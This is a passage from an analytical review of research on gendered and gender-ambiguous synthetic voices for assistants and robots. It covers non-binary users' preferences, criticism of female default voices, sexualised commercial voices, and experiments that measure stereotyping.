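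In *Voices of ‘cyborg awesomeness’*, Hope and Székely (2025) played seven voice samples to 12 non-binary device users. Some samples went beyond what a human speaker can do. The participants were asked whether each voice affirmed their gender and whether they would want that kind of control on their device.

| Sample | Average pitch (Hz) | Affirmed their gender (of 12) | Wanted the control (of 12) |
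|---|---|---|---|
| Breathy | 203 | 1 at most | 9 |
| Tense | 127 | 7 | 11 |
| Greatly shortened vocal tract | 193 | 3 | 12 |
| Greatly lengthened vocal tract | 99 | 5 | 12 |
| Blend, 75% first speaker | 194 | 0 | 12 |
| Blend, 75% second speaker | 123 | 9 | 12 |
| Changes from one speaker to another mid-sentence | 169 | 6 | 9 |

Nine of the 12 participants felt affirmed by the most popular voice, and six felt affirmed even by the voice that changed speaker mid-sentence. Participants often wanted a control even when they disliked the sample that demonstrated it. Some liked voices because they did not sound human, which developers of assistants usually try to avoid.

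Pitch may explain much of the pattern. Few or no participants felt affirmed by the three samples above 190 Hz, while between five and nine felt affirmed by each of the three below 130 Hz. Participants may have rejected the breathy sample because it was high rather than because it was breathy. Many were happy with a voice whose pitch was close to a typical man's, but none of the samples held a steady pitch near 155 Hz, so the study cannot show whether these users would have preferred a typical gender-ambiguous voice.

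Hope's studies recruited from lists of non-binary device users who had agreed to take part in research, so some people may have answered several times. The studies are good evidence that users want different things, but they cannot show how common each preference is.

Device users of any gender also need a voice to stay the same once they have chosen it. Weinberg, who has used a device for more than 13 years, refined an AI-generated voice with an Argentine accent. When ElevenLabs updated its model, the accent sometimes changed in the middle of a sentence.

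### Who or what is non-binary?

In *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, De Cet and colleagues argue that a voice meant to represent non-binary people should not be called "ambiguous". The word places the voice between male and female, and "ambi-" means "both". Applied to a person, it can also imply that their gender is unclear, when they may be certain of it. De Cet and colleagues recommend "non-binary", "any gender" or "queer" for voices that represent people with those identities. They would keep "ambiguous" for voices meant only to make gender less noticeable, as in an experiment.

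In one study, 18 non-binary Americans labeled four synthetic voices without being told that the voices came from gender-expansive speakers. Of the 72 labels, 39 included gender-expansive language. The most common were "nonbinary" (nine), "any gender" (seven) and a mix of masculine and feminine (five). Only two participants used binary labels for all four voices.

De Cet and colleagues take this as a sign that non-binary people often prefer "non-binary" or "any gender" for such voices. The survey supports this only weakly, because participants were describing what they heard, not saying which label they would find respectful. Almost half of the labels contained no gender-expansive term. One participant thought a voice sounded like a young man's and that the speaker might be non-binary, treating the sound and the identity as separate.

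Calling a machine's voice "non-binary" raises the worry that a company is attaching a human identity to a product. De Cet avoids the term in the thesis because the research aimed to reduce gendering, not to represent a particular identity. CereProc quotes an Accenture executive who described Sam as a "non-binary" voice that could be built into any software. Non-binary people helped to develop Sam, which gives the label some basis. But a company can use the voice to sell insurance or refuse a refund, and non-binary people have no obvious control over that. The label may also suggest that non-binary people share a recognisable sound, and Hope's recordings give little reason to think so.

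Developers could avoid much of this dispute by saying what a label describes. When a non-binary person speaks through a device, the voice belongs to a non-binary speaker, even if every stranger hears a man. An assistant has no gender identity, but its developer can accurately say that non-binary people provided the recordings, or that listeners found the voice ambiguous. A device's voice menu may not need gender labels. Most of the users Székely and Hope polled preferred voices without "male" and "female" labels, and one of the three who tried the palette asked for simple descriptions of what each control does.

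## Why do voice assistants sound female by default, and what harm has been shown?

In the United States, the four best-known voice assistants of the 2010s all started out with a female voice.

| Assistant | First American voice | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple, 2011) | Female | Male option in 2013; no preset voice in English from 2021; a less gendered voice in 2022 |
| Cortana (Microsoft, 2014) | Female | Microsoft dropped Cortana from Windows in 2023 |
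| Alexa (Amazon, 2014) | Female | Masculine option in 2021, with the female voice still preselected |
| Google Assistant (2016) | Female | Male option in 2017; by 2019, colours as labels and random assignment in some languages |

Apple gave British and French users a male Siri by default in 2011, so the software did not require a woman's voice.

The companies gave different reasons for choosing female voices. Amazon said that Alexa's voice did best in customer tests. Microsoft considered a female voice more suitable for a helpful, supportive assistant, and took Cortana's name and American voice from a female character in the *Halo* video games. Google staff later said that the company's older speech software worked better with female voices.

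Google's reason no longer applied once neural networks could produce good male voices. Amazon's test may have been sound, but some customers may like a female voice because they expect an assistant to be a woman. Microsoft's reason is close to the stereotype that critics object to.

### From a preset to a menu

Apple moved most clearly away from a female default. From 2021, people setting up a device in English had to choose a Siri voice, and the menu numbered the voices instead of calling them male or female. The voice Apple added in 2022 was recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community and sounded less clearly male or female than the others. Google replaced gender labels with colours, and in several languages it gave each new user one of two voices at random. Amazon added an alternative voice but kept its existing default.

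Newer assistants launched with a choice of voices. OpenAI gave ChatGPT five in 2023, with names such as Juniper, Ember and Breeze. It withdrew one of them, Sky, in 2024 after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, though OpenAI said another actress had recorded it. People still hear a gender in voices that are not labelled with one. Most participants in Fujii and colleagues' experiment heard Juniper as feminine and Breeze as masculine.

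Companies are also starting to let users adjust how a voice speaks. Google was testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of its assistant Gemini in July 2026, as Pal (2026) reports in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*. None of these controls sets gender, although changing the warmth or energy could affect how feminine a voice seems.

### UNESCO's argument

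In 2019, UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, published the best-known criticism of female defaults, *I'd Blush If I Could*, by West, Kraut and Chew. The title is the reply Siri once gave to a user who called it a sexist name.

UNESCO argued that an obedient assistant with a female voice presents women as docile helpers who are always available and put up with abuse. Such an assistant answers at once, carries out blunt commands, and cannot object to a hostile tone or walk away. The report drew on research into unconscious bias, which suggests that people link two ideas more strongly the more often they meet them together. Someone who gives orders to a female voice several times a day would therefore come to link women more closely with serving. UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default, look into voices that are neither male nor female, and program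 assistants to discourage insults.

The prediction about behaviour holds only if users hear the assistant as female, treat it differently as a result, and carry that treatment over to real women.

Even if female default voices do not change anyone's behaviour, a person may still find it demeaning that companies repeatedly cast women as servants. Experiments on users can test whether the voices do further harm, but they cannot settle this objection.

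### Do users hear a woman?

When asked, most people identify a clearly female synthetic voice as female, as they did with the female version of Kim, Mooshammer and Etzrodt's assistant. Even a name is enough to suggest a gender. In an experiment described below, participants thought of a text-only assistant as more female when it was named Jennifer and more male when it was named Charles.

It is less clear how often users think about an assistant's gender in everyday use. About half of the participants in the study by Fortunati and colleagues talked about Alexa without any gendered words. UNESCO's argument could hold even if users don't think about gender, since an association could form without their noticing. But they would still have to hear the voice as a woman's in some way, and a survey answer is only indirect evidence of that.

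### Sexual remarks and insults

Users direct sexual abuse at assistants. UNESCO's report cites Robin Labs, which made an assistant for drivers and found that at least 5% of interactions were sexually explicit. It also cites a writer for Cortana, who said that many early questions were about Cortana's sex life. In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser reported that about 4% of conversations with a chatbot their university team had run on Alexa were sexual.

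Critics also objected to how the assistants replied to sexual insults. When the journalist Leah Fessler tested several of them for Quartz in 2017, they often responded with jokes, thanks or evasion. Apple and Amazon have since replaced some of these replies with plainer ones that do not play along.

These records show that abuse is common enough to matter, but not that a female voice causes it, since some users say obscene things to any new machine to see what it will do. To isolate the effect of gender, researchers have to compare female assistants with otherwise similar male ones. Brahnam and De Angeli made this comparison in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (2012) and found that female chatbots attracted more sexual comments and swearing than male ones. Users typed to these chatbots, so the study shows the effect of presenting a chatbot as female, not of giving it a female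 voice.

Blunt commands are weaker evidence of sexism than sexual insults are, because people may be treating the assistant as a machine. *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) describes a study in which Swiss office workers used three kinds of assistant in virtual reality. With a desk robot, most stared at the screen and gave orders such as "tell me". With a lifelike human figure, Johan or Johanna, they tended to turn towards it, greet it and say "please" and "thank you". If smart speakers work the same way, people may be curt with Alexa because it doesn't seem human enough, rather than because it seems female.

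### Flirtatious voices for sale

Companies now sell voices as standalone products, and some are designed to be sexual. In 2025, ElevenLabs' website listed "seductive" and "sultry" among its top three categories of emotional voice, and nearly all the voices in such categories were female. The company later gave categories such as "flirty" and "submissive" two male and two female personas each. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* tested whether the male and female personas were also portrayed equally.

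The researchers took the most popular female and male voice from each of three categories, "flirt", "flirty" and "temptress". The personas had names such as "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue". For comparison, they used four ordinary voices, such as a news anchor and a documentary narrator. Each flirtatious voice read both the suggestive script from ElevenLabs' website and excerpts from the Rainbow Passage, a neutral text that speech researchers often use. The ordinary voices read only the neutral text. The sound of each voice conveyed its gender to listeners.

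The 120 listeners lived in the United States or Canada. They were women and men with different patterns of attraction, including many attracted to their own gender. After each clip, they picked the three most suitable adjectives from a list of 36. Overall, they chose dominant and positive words more often for male voices, and submissive and sexual words more often for female voices. They chose negative words about equally often for both.

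The results for the neutral text show how much of this came from the voices themselves. The table gives the share of adjectives chosen for the six flirtatious voices that were sexual.

| Voices | Suggestive script | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57% | 36% |
| Male | 46% | 18% |

Five of the 36 adjectives were sexual, so listeners choosing at random would have picked them 14% of the time. When the voices read a neutral text, listeners picked sexual adjectives for the male voices at close to that rate. Their descriptions of two of the three male voices changed from "seductive", "sensual" and "creepy" to "confident", "serious" and "intense". They described two of the three female voices as "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" whatever the text.

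This may reflect how ElevenLabs designs its male and female personas as much as any double standard among listeners, because the voices differed in more than gender. ElevenLabs generated them from written descriptions that included breathiness for all three flirtatious women, but described the men as "smooth" or compared them to aged whiskey. The researchers suggest that the breathiness and sighs kept the women sounding sexual without the script. The flirtatious men also had much deeper voices than the ordinary men, averaging 70 Hz compared with 111 Hz, while the two groups of women differed little in pitch, at 205 and 211 Hz.

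The significance tests are also limited because they allowed for differences between listeners but not between voices. Other listeners would probably respond to these ten voices in a similar way, but the tests provide little evidence about whether other male and female voices would differ as these did.

When the flirtatious female voices read the suggestive script, the 25 men attracted only to women chose more sexual and fewer negative adjectives for them than the other groups did. Another man said one voice sounded "more like a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". The researchers came across a single gender-neutral persona on the site, an ageless being called "The abyssal echo".

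The study provides good evidence that a major supplier sells caricatures of women and that listeners notice. It provides less evidence about an ordinary assistant reading out the weather, because the voices were meant to be flirtatious and the listeners described them without having to give them orders or work with them.

### Credibility depends on the task

Sounding or looking feminine can raise or lower an assistant's credibility, depending on its task. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked people to rate the credibility, a combination of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, of assistants that performed either a stereotypically feminine or a stereotypically masculine task. People rated the assistants they perceived as very feminine the most credible of all on feminine tasks and the least credible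 on masculine ones. The task made no difference for assistants they perceived as masculine.

The paper's abstract describes the assistants as appearing female or male, which could refer to a voice, a name or a picture, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would judge a voice alone. The results also depend partly on how feminine each participant found the assistant, which the researchers could not assign at random. A participant who found an assistant unconvincing at a masculine task might have rated it as more feminine for that reason.

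If the pattern holds for voices, it matters for general-purpose assistants because they handle many kinds of task. A user might trust a female assistant's recipe but doubt its advice about car repairs, although the same software produced both. A male assistant would not face that penalty. This supports the claim that people apply gender stereotypes to assistants. However, the stereotype is about what women are good at, while UNESCO was worried about obedience.

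### Less money for Johanna

In 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick reported in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* that people paid a female assistant less than a male one for the same work. The 189 participants did office tasks in virtual reality with a text chatbot, a desk robot or one of two human-looking assistants, Johan and Johanna, all based on the same language model. Participants received real money to divide between themselves and the assistants (Landymore, 2026, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*).

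Participants paid Johanna, the female AI assistant, 10.25% less than Johan, the male one, and this gap appeared among both women and men. The paper, quoted in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026), reports no significant difference in how much participants trusted the two assistants or credited them for the work. In interviews, participants said they had no preference for male or female characteristics in an AI.

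The assistants' gender came from a name and a visible body. The Swiss office study used the same names and the same three types of assistant, so the Limerick team may have used the same figures. In the Swiss study, Johan and Johanna each had a face, a physique and clothes. Participants also talked to the assistants, so the voices may have differed too. If they did, the effects of voice, name and picture on the pay gap cannot be separated.

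A difference between the two figures could explain some of the gap. Participants found Johanna less human-like than Johan, and they paid both human-looking assistants more than the desk robot. If people pay more for a more human-like assistant, Johanna may have earned less because her figure was less convincing. Participants may also have seen her as less human because she was female, which would itself be troubling. With only one male and one female figure, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Several figures of each gender, matched beforehand for realism, would give a better test.

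### Labels, managers and a card game

Other experiments have conveyed gender without a voice, and their results vary. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. In this game, both players do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but a player gains most by betraying a partner who cooperates. Participants exploited AI partners labelled female more than they exploited women, and distrusted AI partners labelled male more than they distrusted men. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), the university LMU's account of the study, describes a smaller contrast, reporting that people treated AI and human partners with the same label similarly, except that they exploited female AI more.

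Some of that extra exploitation is probably unrelated to gender, because people are often more willing to exploit AI than humans. The more relevant finding is that participants treated male and female AI differently, in ways that resembled their treatment of men and women. This shows that people's gender stereotypes affect how they treat machines. UNESCO's warning also depends on the reverse, that how people treat machines affects their gender stereotypes.

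Studies of gender bias against AI managers have produced mixed results. According to Trinity College Dublin's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), Cui and Yasseri found that people reacted more negatively when a female AI manager denied them a reward than when a male one did. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people rated AI managers that had either selected them as the best player or passed them over. When the manager appeared only in text, its gender had no significant effect on ratings of fairness, trust, competence or leadership, whatever the decision. The researchers calculated that they could have detected an effect of f = 0.121, or about 1.4% of the variation in ratings, so a large bias is unlikely under those conditions. As the paper's title indicates, giving the manager a visual form did change people's evaluations. Gender mentioned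 only in text may be too weak a cue to trigger the stereotypes that a face or voice would.

Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, measured what people did instead of what they thought. In each round of an online game, a player tried to find valuable cards among 35. A green card, always visible, was worth 10 tokens, a hidden blue card 24 and a hidden red card 40. Players could search for themselves by choosing a probability of success, E, and paying 25E² tokens. If the search succeeded, they could take the red card, and if it failed they got the green one. Their expected earnings were:

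40E + 10(1 − E) − 25E²

This is highest at E = 0.6, where it equals 19 tokens. Players could also leave the search to an assistant at no cost. The assistant took only the blue card when it succeeded, so with a success rate of e it earned 10 + 14e tokens on average. It was therefore worth using if it succeeded 80% of the time, which earned 21.2 tokens, but not if it succeeded 60% of the time, which earned 18.4.

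The assistant was either a program or a person whose searches the researchers had recorded earlier. It was named Jennifer, named Charles or left unnamed, and it had no voice or picture. The table shows how often the 660 participants let it search.

| Assistant | Jennifer | Charles | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, 60% success | 62% | 58% | 63% |
| Virtual, 80% success | 70% | 68% | 74% |
| Human, 60% success | 54% | 62% | 53% |
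| Human, 80% success | 69% | 69% | 63% |

Participants used a weaker virtual assistant less when it was named Charles than when it was named Jennifer, but the pattern reversed when the assistant was human. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may reverse the stereotype they apply to humans because they are used to virtual assistants being female.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the reported significance of these differences matches a calculation that treats every round as a separate person's choice. Each participant actually played ten rounds with each assistant. When the researchers accounted for this in a further analysis, neither name significantly changed how often participants as a whole used a virtual assistant. Among women, the name Charles lowered use of the weaker virtual assistant by 13 percentage points compared with no name. The name Jennifer lowered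 it by 11 points, but that result was not significant at the usual threshold. Men's choices did not depend on the names. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people use a program more readily because it has a woman's name.

Together, these studies make it likely that people sometimes treat male and female assistants differently. But the direction of the difference depends on the task and the measure, and several of the clearest results come from names, labels or bodies. There is much less evidence that a female voice by itself leads people to expect obedience.

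### Does the treatment carry over to women?

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether experience with a virtual assistant affects how people choose between men and women. The 637 new participants first played ten rounds with a virtual Jennifer, a virtual Charles or an unnamed program, and this assistant succeeded either 60% or 80% of the time. They then chose Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas or Richard as a human assistant for another ten rounds. The researchers told them that all four succeeded 80% of the time, so they had no practical reason to prefer one.

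More than 60% of participants chose a woman, whichever virtual assistant they had used before. Among those who had used the weaker program, 63% chose a woman after using Jennifer, 70% after Charles and 63% after the unnamed version. The differences between assistants were not significant for either the weaker or the better program.

The one exception was among women who had used the weaker program. Of these women, 73% chose a female human assistant after using Charles, compared with 53% after Jennifer and 44% after the unnamed program. Disappointment with a male program apparently put some women off male assistants. This finding needs repeating, because the comparison between Charles and the unnamed program involved only about 90 women and the researchers examined several subgroups. The study did not find the effect UNESCO feared, since neither men nor women became significantly less likely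 to choose a woman after using a poor female program.

The strong preference for Mary and Elizabeth fits UNESCO's view that society links women with assisting. But people who had just used an unnamed program showed it too, so the experiment cannot show whether years of female voice assistants helped create it.

The first experiment found an apparent sign of carry-over that is hard to accept. After the game, participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction speeds to measure whether someone links women or men more readily with pleasant words. Everyone had played with both a better and a weaker version of their assistant, in random order. Playing with the better Jennifer first raised the estimated probability of an association favouring women by 46 percentage points, and playing with the better Charles first lowered it by 47. It is implausible that the order of two short blocks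 of a card game had such a large effect. Even if the effect were real, it would mean that a competent female assistant improves people's associations with women, which is closer to a benefit than to the harm UNESCO described.

The second experiment is the more direct test and found little carry-over, but it does not refute UNESCO's concern, which was about years of daily use. The participants used the program for a single session, and they never heard a voice, gave a spoken order or had a chance to be rude. Choosing someone to search for cards is also very different from interrupting a colleague or expecting her to take the notes.

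### Preference and freedom of choice

Companies have defended female voices as what users want, but the evidence for a general preference is weak. Videira and DeAndrea found no overall preference for female assistants over male ones. In Danielescu and colleagues' survey, men strongly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one. A single preset would therefore suit many users poorly.

A better defence is that people should be free to choose a female voice, for whatever reason. Some find one easier to understand or are used to it. Apple's solution gives users more of this freedom than a preset does, because someone who never opens the settings has not really chosen a voice. This defence does not fully answer UNESCO, however, because UNESCO expected the harm to fall on women in general, not on the users who picked the voice, and a user's consent does not settle whether other people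 are harmed.

No study lasting months or years appears to have shown that using a female assistant changes how people treat women. Asking new users to pick a voice takes only a few seconds, so a company could reasonably do it because it suspects harm or finds a female default demeaning. Taking female voices away from people who want them would need a stronger case.

Researchers could look for such a change by using Google's practice of giving new users a voice at random. Simply comparing people who use male and female voices would not be enough, because those who pick a female voice may already differ in their attitudes. Researchers could follow people assigned to each voice for a year, check who switched, and record how participants speak to women and men in a joint task. If the two groups behaved alike after a year of daily commands, UNESCO's prediction would be much harder to defend.

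## Does a gender-ambiguous voice weaken gender stereotypes?

Supporters of ambiguous voices hope that people who can't tell a machine's gender will not apply gender stereotypes to it. People would have to see the machine as less male or female, attribute fewer stereotyped traits to it, such as gentleness or assertiveness, and treat it differently as a result. Researchers have mostly tested these outcomes separately, and a voice that achieves one may not achieve the others. For example, users who can't tell whether an assistant is male or female may still be rude to it.

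There is some reason to expect a gender-ambiguous voice to affect stereotyping. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia and Lisy (2023) reviewed research on the gender of humanoid robots. According to De Cet's summary, a robot's gender has no consistent effect on how much people like or accept it, but consistently leads people to stereotype it. Of the researchers in the review, 78% used voice as the main way to give a robot a gender, so the voice is an obvious feature to change.

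### Robots with gendered bodies and jobs

A robot's voice is also much easier to change than its body or its job. In *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?*, Torre, Lagerstedt and colleagues (2023) used a video experiment to test whether an ambiguous voice could offset the effects of body and job on how people gender a robot. Across 111 assessments, they found evidence that people gendered the robots less with the voice than without it. As noted earlier, adding the voice did not reduce trust in stereotypically masculine or feminine robots.

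This comparison does not show that the voice worked because it was ambiguous. A clearly male voice might also make a feminine-looking robot seem less feminine, because it would conflict with the robot's body. But a male voice would presumably make a masculine-looking robot seem even more masculine, while an ambiguous voice could make either robot seem less gendered. De Cet also notes that listeners tended to hear the voice as slightly feminine, so it was not perfectly balanced.

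### Drawing a robot from its voice

In *Sketching Robots*, De Cet, Sturdee and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of robot a voice brings to mind. Each of 180 people heard one voice in one job scenario, then spent 10 to 15 minutes sketching the robot they imagined. They also explained their drawings and said whether they had a gender in mind. The researchers looked for gender cues in the robots' body shape, hair, face and clothing.

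The experiment had five combinations of voice and job. A female voice presented a stereotypically feminine job, such as secretary, and a male voice presented a stereotypically masculine one, such as security guard. An ambiguous voice, Sam, presented both kinds of job and a neutral one, tour guide. Listeners in an earlier test had found Sam the most balanced of six candidates.

According to De Cet, everyone who heard the female voice drew a feminine robot, and everyone who heard the male voice drew a masculine one. Most people who heard Sam, the gender-ambiguous voice, drew a robot that looked neutral or mixed the two. One drawing of a robot in the feminine job looked feminine overall but had a beard, a strong jaw and a suit. But several people who heard Sam as a tour guide drew or described a male robot.

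The comparisons within each gendered job are good evidence that the voice made a difference, because the job stayed the same. The tour guide results are harder to interpret because nobody heard a male or female tour guide, so it is unclear how much Sam reduced gendering in that job. De Cet also regrets asking about the intended gender in an open question, because a rating scale would have left less room for misinterpretation.

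Sam's robotic sound could also explain the result. Listeners later rated Sam the least human-like of six ambiguous voices, and people who hear a mechanical voice may imagine a box on wheels and draw it without hair, hips or clothes to suggest a gender. To rule this out, researchers would need to include male and female voices that sound just as mechanical.

### Building a robot from parts

In *From Voice to Form*, De Cet, Hashmati and colleagues (2026) turned features of the earlier sketches into 3D-printed heads, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet. The parts ranged from human-like to machine-like and came in masculine, feminine and neutral designs. Each of 45 participants heard a robot tour guide introduce itself in a masculine, feminine or ambiguous voice, then built a robot to match. The job was the same for all three voices, so it could not explain differences between them.

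The masculine voice led people to choose more masculine parts, and the feminine voice more feminine ones. People who heard the ambiguous voice used fewer human-like parts and more that combined human and machine features. De Cet reports that they also used fewer gendered parts, but most of the torsos they chose were masculine, and they chose masculine torsos more often than people who heard the feminine voice did.

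That last comparison is weak evidence of a masculine default, because any voice that sounds less feminine might lead people to choose fewer feminine torsos. The masculine majority is stronger evidence, because only a third of the torsos would have been masculine if people had chosen evenly among masculine, feminine and neutral ones. De Cet infers that people give up feminine cues more easily than masculine ones.

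Participants' ratings of their finished robots did not differ between the three voices. Some participants called a robot neutral even though it contained gendered parts. They may have built in associations that they did not notice or report. Alternatively, the researchers may have labelled a broad torso masculine when participants thought it just looked robotic. The interviews somewhat favour the first explanation, since participants described adapting their designs to the voice. The ratings could also have missed a real difference, because with about 15 people per voice, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

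De Cet and colleagues conclude that starting a design from an ambiguous voice helps reduce gendering. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that doing so reduces feminine features more than masculine ones.

### A neutral machine or a male one?

The clearest evidence for the masculine default comes from machines without voices. De Cet cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, which found that people overwhelmingly perceived chatbots without explicit gender cues as male. Text chatbots have no pitch or formants, so a masculine-sounding voice cannot explain this result. De Cet also cites a large analysis of images of humanoid robots, in which most robots seemed masculine or neutral and few seemed feminine or androgynous.

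De Cet suggests several causes. In Italian, the masculine form of a job title is usually the default. People also associate technology with men, and they see robots in films long before they meet real ones. Many famous fictional robots are male, including C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Bender from *Futurama*, while female ones such as Rosie from *The Jetsons* often do domestic or supporting work. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments on ambiguous voices do not show how much each contributes.

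Several supposedly ambiguous voices have also sounded male to most listeners. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants* (Längle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2024), a speech company changed the pitch and formants of a female German voice to make what the researchers called a non-binary voice. Of the 161 people who heard it, 65.2% rated it as male, 24.8% as neutral and 10% as female.

The table compares this voice with three others. The researchers used different scales, so the last column shows how far each average lies from the midpoint towards one end, as a percentage. A clearly male voice would be 100% of the way to the male end.

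| Voice | Starting point | Average rating | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (Mooshammer and Etzrodt) | One synthetic voice, pitch and formants changed | 2.82, from 1 (male) to 5 (female) | 9% towards male |
| Non-binary voice (Längle and colleagues) | Female voice, pitch and formants changed | 3.14, from 1 (male) to 9 (female) | 47% towards male |
| Ambiguous assistant (*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*) | Male voice, raised by two semitones | 3.93, from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine) | 47% towards male |
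| Averaged voice (Székely and colleagues) | One woman's and one man's embeddings | 2.7, from 1 (female) to 5 (male) | 15% towards female |

The masculine default may not explain all of these leanings. Raising a typical man's voice by two semitones moves it less than halfway to the midpoint between male and female pitch. The pitch or formants of Längle and colleagues' voice may have been too low. The averaged voice leaned slightly female, so an ambiguous voice does not have to sound male.

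Both of the voices that leaned strongly towards male had passed a small pretest. Längle and colleagues chose their voice with the help of five students. The other voice, an assistant raised by two semitones, averaged 3.25 among 16 people in its pretest, close to the midpoint, but 3.93 in the main experiment. A developer who tests a voice on only a handful of listeners could therefore replace a female-sounding assistant with a male-sounding one by mistake.

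Even replacing the female voice with a male one would answer UNESCO's objection to casting women as servants, but it would also strengthen the association between men and technology. If people hear the assistant as an expert rather than a servant, they would come to associate expertise with men. A designer who wants to weaken both stereotypes needs to check which gender listeners hear once the feminine cues are gone.

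### Does an ambiguous voice attract fewer stereotyped traits?

Längle and colleagues also measured stereotyped traits directly. Their 318 German-speaking participants, 168 women and 150 men, were 27 years old on average. Each heard a female, male or non-binary assistant respond to one customer looking for word-processing software and another looking for a pen. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how well 12 traits described the assistant. The traits came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire that classes some traits, such as "tender" and "gentle", as stereotypically feminine and others as stereotypically masculine.

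| Voice | Listeners | Feminine traits | Masculine traits | Significance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 81 | 4.56 | 2.53 | p < 0.001 |
| Male | 76 | 3.66 | 3.90 | p = 0.085 |
| Non-binary | 161 | 3.47 | 3.54 | p = 0.49 |

Listeners attributed feminine and masculine traits to the non-binary voice about equally. Längle and colleagues conclude that listeners did not apply gender stereotypes to it, even though most heard it as male.

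The male voice's feminine and masculine scores did not differ significantly either, so a company could apparently avoid the strong feminine stereotype just by using a male voice. The non-binary voice still had some advantage, because its masculine score was significantly lower than the male voice's (3.54 against 3.90).

The statistical test may have understated that advantage. Längle and colleagues compared the feminine and masculine scores as if they came from different people, although every listener gave both. If the two scores vary by similar amounts and have a correlation of r, a test that takes the pairing into account changes the t statistic, which measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, to:

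t_paired = t / √(1 − r)

People who rate one set of traits highly may also rate the other highly, which would make r positive. The difference would be significant for the male voice if the correlation were at least about 0.25, but for the non-binary voice it would have to be at least about 0.88. The appropriate test might therefore show that the male voice attracted masculine stereotypes and the non-binary one did not. If r is negative, the evidence for a difference is weaker for both voices.

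Opposing stereotypes could also cancel out in the averages, if listeners who heard a man chose masculine traits and those who heard a woman chose feminine ones. The researchers could check by comparing the roughly 105 people who heard the non-binary voice as male with the 40 who heard it as neutral. If both groups gave balanced ratings, the voice would have weakened stereotypes even among people who assigned it a gender.

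The original voice used to make an ambiguous one may also matter. Tolmeijer and colleagues lowered the pitch of a female voice, and listeners still associated it with feminine traits such as delicacy and sensitivity. A voice that leans male loses feminine associations more easily, but this may have little to do with ambiguity.

### Do people treat it differently?

People sometimes behave differently towards male and female robots. De Cet describes an experiment by Siegel and colleagues in which a robot asked museum visitors for a donation. Men were more likely to give money to a female robot, while women showed little preference. An ambiguous voice could reduce such differences, but few researchers have observed how people behave towards one.

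In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang told participants that they were testing a new smart speaker, while an experimenter behind a partition controlled its replies. Each participant completed six shopping tasks with six assistants, whose names, such as Cloud and Galaxy, did not suggest a gender. The analysis included 21 women and 19 men.

In each task, the assistant misunderstood one of five items, for example by offering a flower instead of flour. It corrected the mistake on the second attempt, then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. Each participant heard both responses in a feminine, a masculine and an ambiguous voice. Two coders watched the recordings and noted interruptions, spoken remarks and non-verbal reactions such as smiles, nods and frowns.

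| Behaviour | Difference between voices | Other significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the assistant during its mistake | Not significant | Men did so in 19.8% of tasks, women in 9.6% |
| Other interruptions per task | Not significant overall | With the ambiguous voice, 0.08 after an apology and 0.33 after a credit |
| Other spoken reactions | Not significant | None |
| Other non-verbal reactions per task | Men: 1.08 to the feminine voice, 0.53 to the masculine | More after apologies than after credits |

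Men interrupted the assistant about twice as often as women did when it made mistakes, whichever voice it used. An ambiguous voice therefore did not noticeably reduce interrupting, the behaviour that most resembles impatience with a servant. But the experiment had only 40 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Men's non-verbal reactions are the best evidence that they treated a feminine voice differently. The gap was largest when the assistant apologised, with 1.47 reactions to the feminine voice and 0.61 to the masculine one. Mahmood and Huang interpret this as men being more sociable with apologetic feminine assistants. But the count included frowns and gestures of confusion as well as smiles, so a higher count did not necessarily mean men were friendlier. The researchers report no significant difference between men's reactions to the ambiguous voice and to either of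 the others.

They also suggest that an ambiguous assistant can encourage politeness by apologising, because people and the assistant interrupted each other less after its apologies than after its offers of credit. Both responses used the same voice, so this comparison does not show that people were more polite to the ambiguous assistant than to the feminine one. The experimenter also triggered the assistant's speech by hand, and the timing may have caused some of the interruptions.

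Some of these findings could be due to chance. The researchers ran 21 tests on the last three behaviours in the table, and about one would be significant by chance. Five were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but each one needs repeating.

Participants also rated the ambiguous assistant as less warm than the feminine one (3.79 against 4.03 out of 5). Mahmood and Huang take this as a sign that ambiguity could separate assistants from the stereotype of the warm, helpful woman. However, participants found the ambiguous voice the least human-like of the three and mostly heard it as masculine, and either could have made it seem less warm. The ratings did not follow stereotypes consistently either, since participants found the feminine assistant more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83).

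The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that an ambiguous voice changes how people treat an assistant. A better test would use a voice that participants themselves hear as ambiguous and that sounds as natural as the male and female voices it is compared with.

### How do the alternatives compare?

An ambiguous voice is one way to avoid a female default. A company could also ask users to choose a voice, vary the voice across users or tasks, or use one that clearly sounds like a machine.

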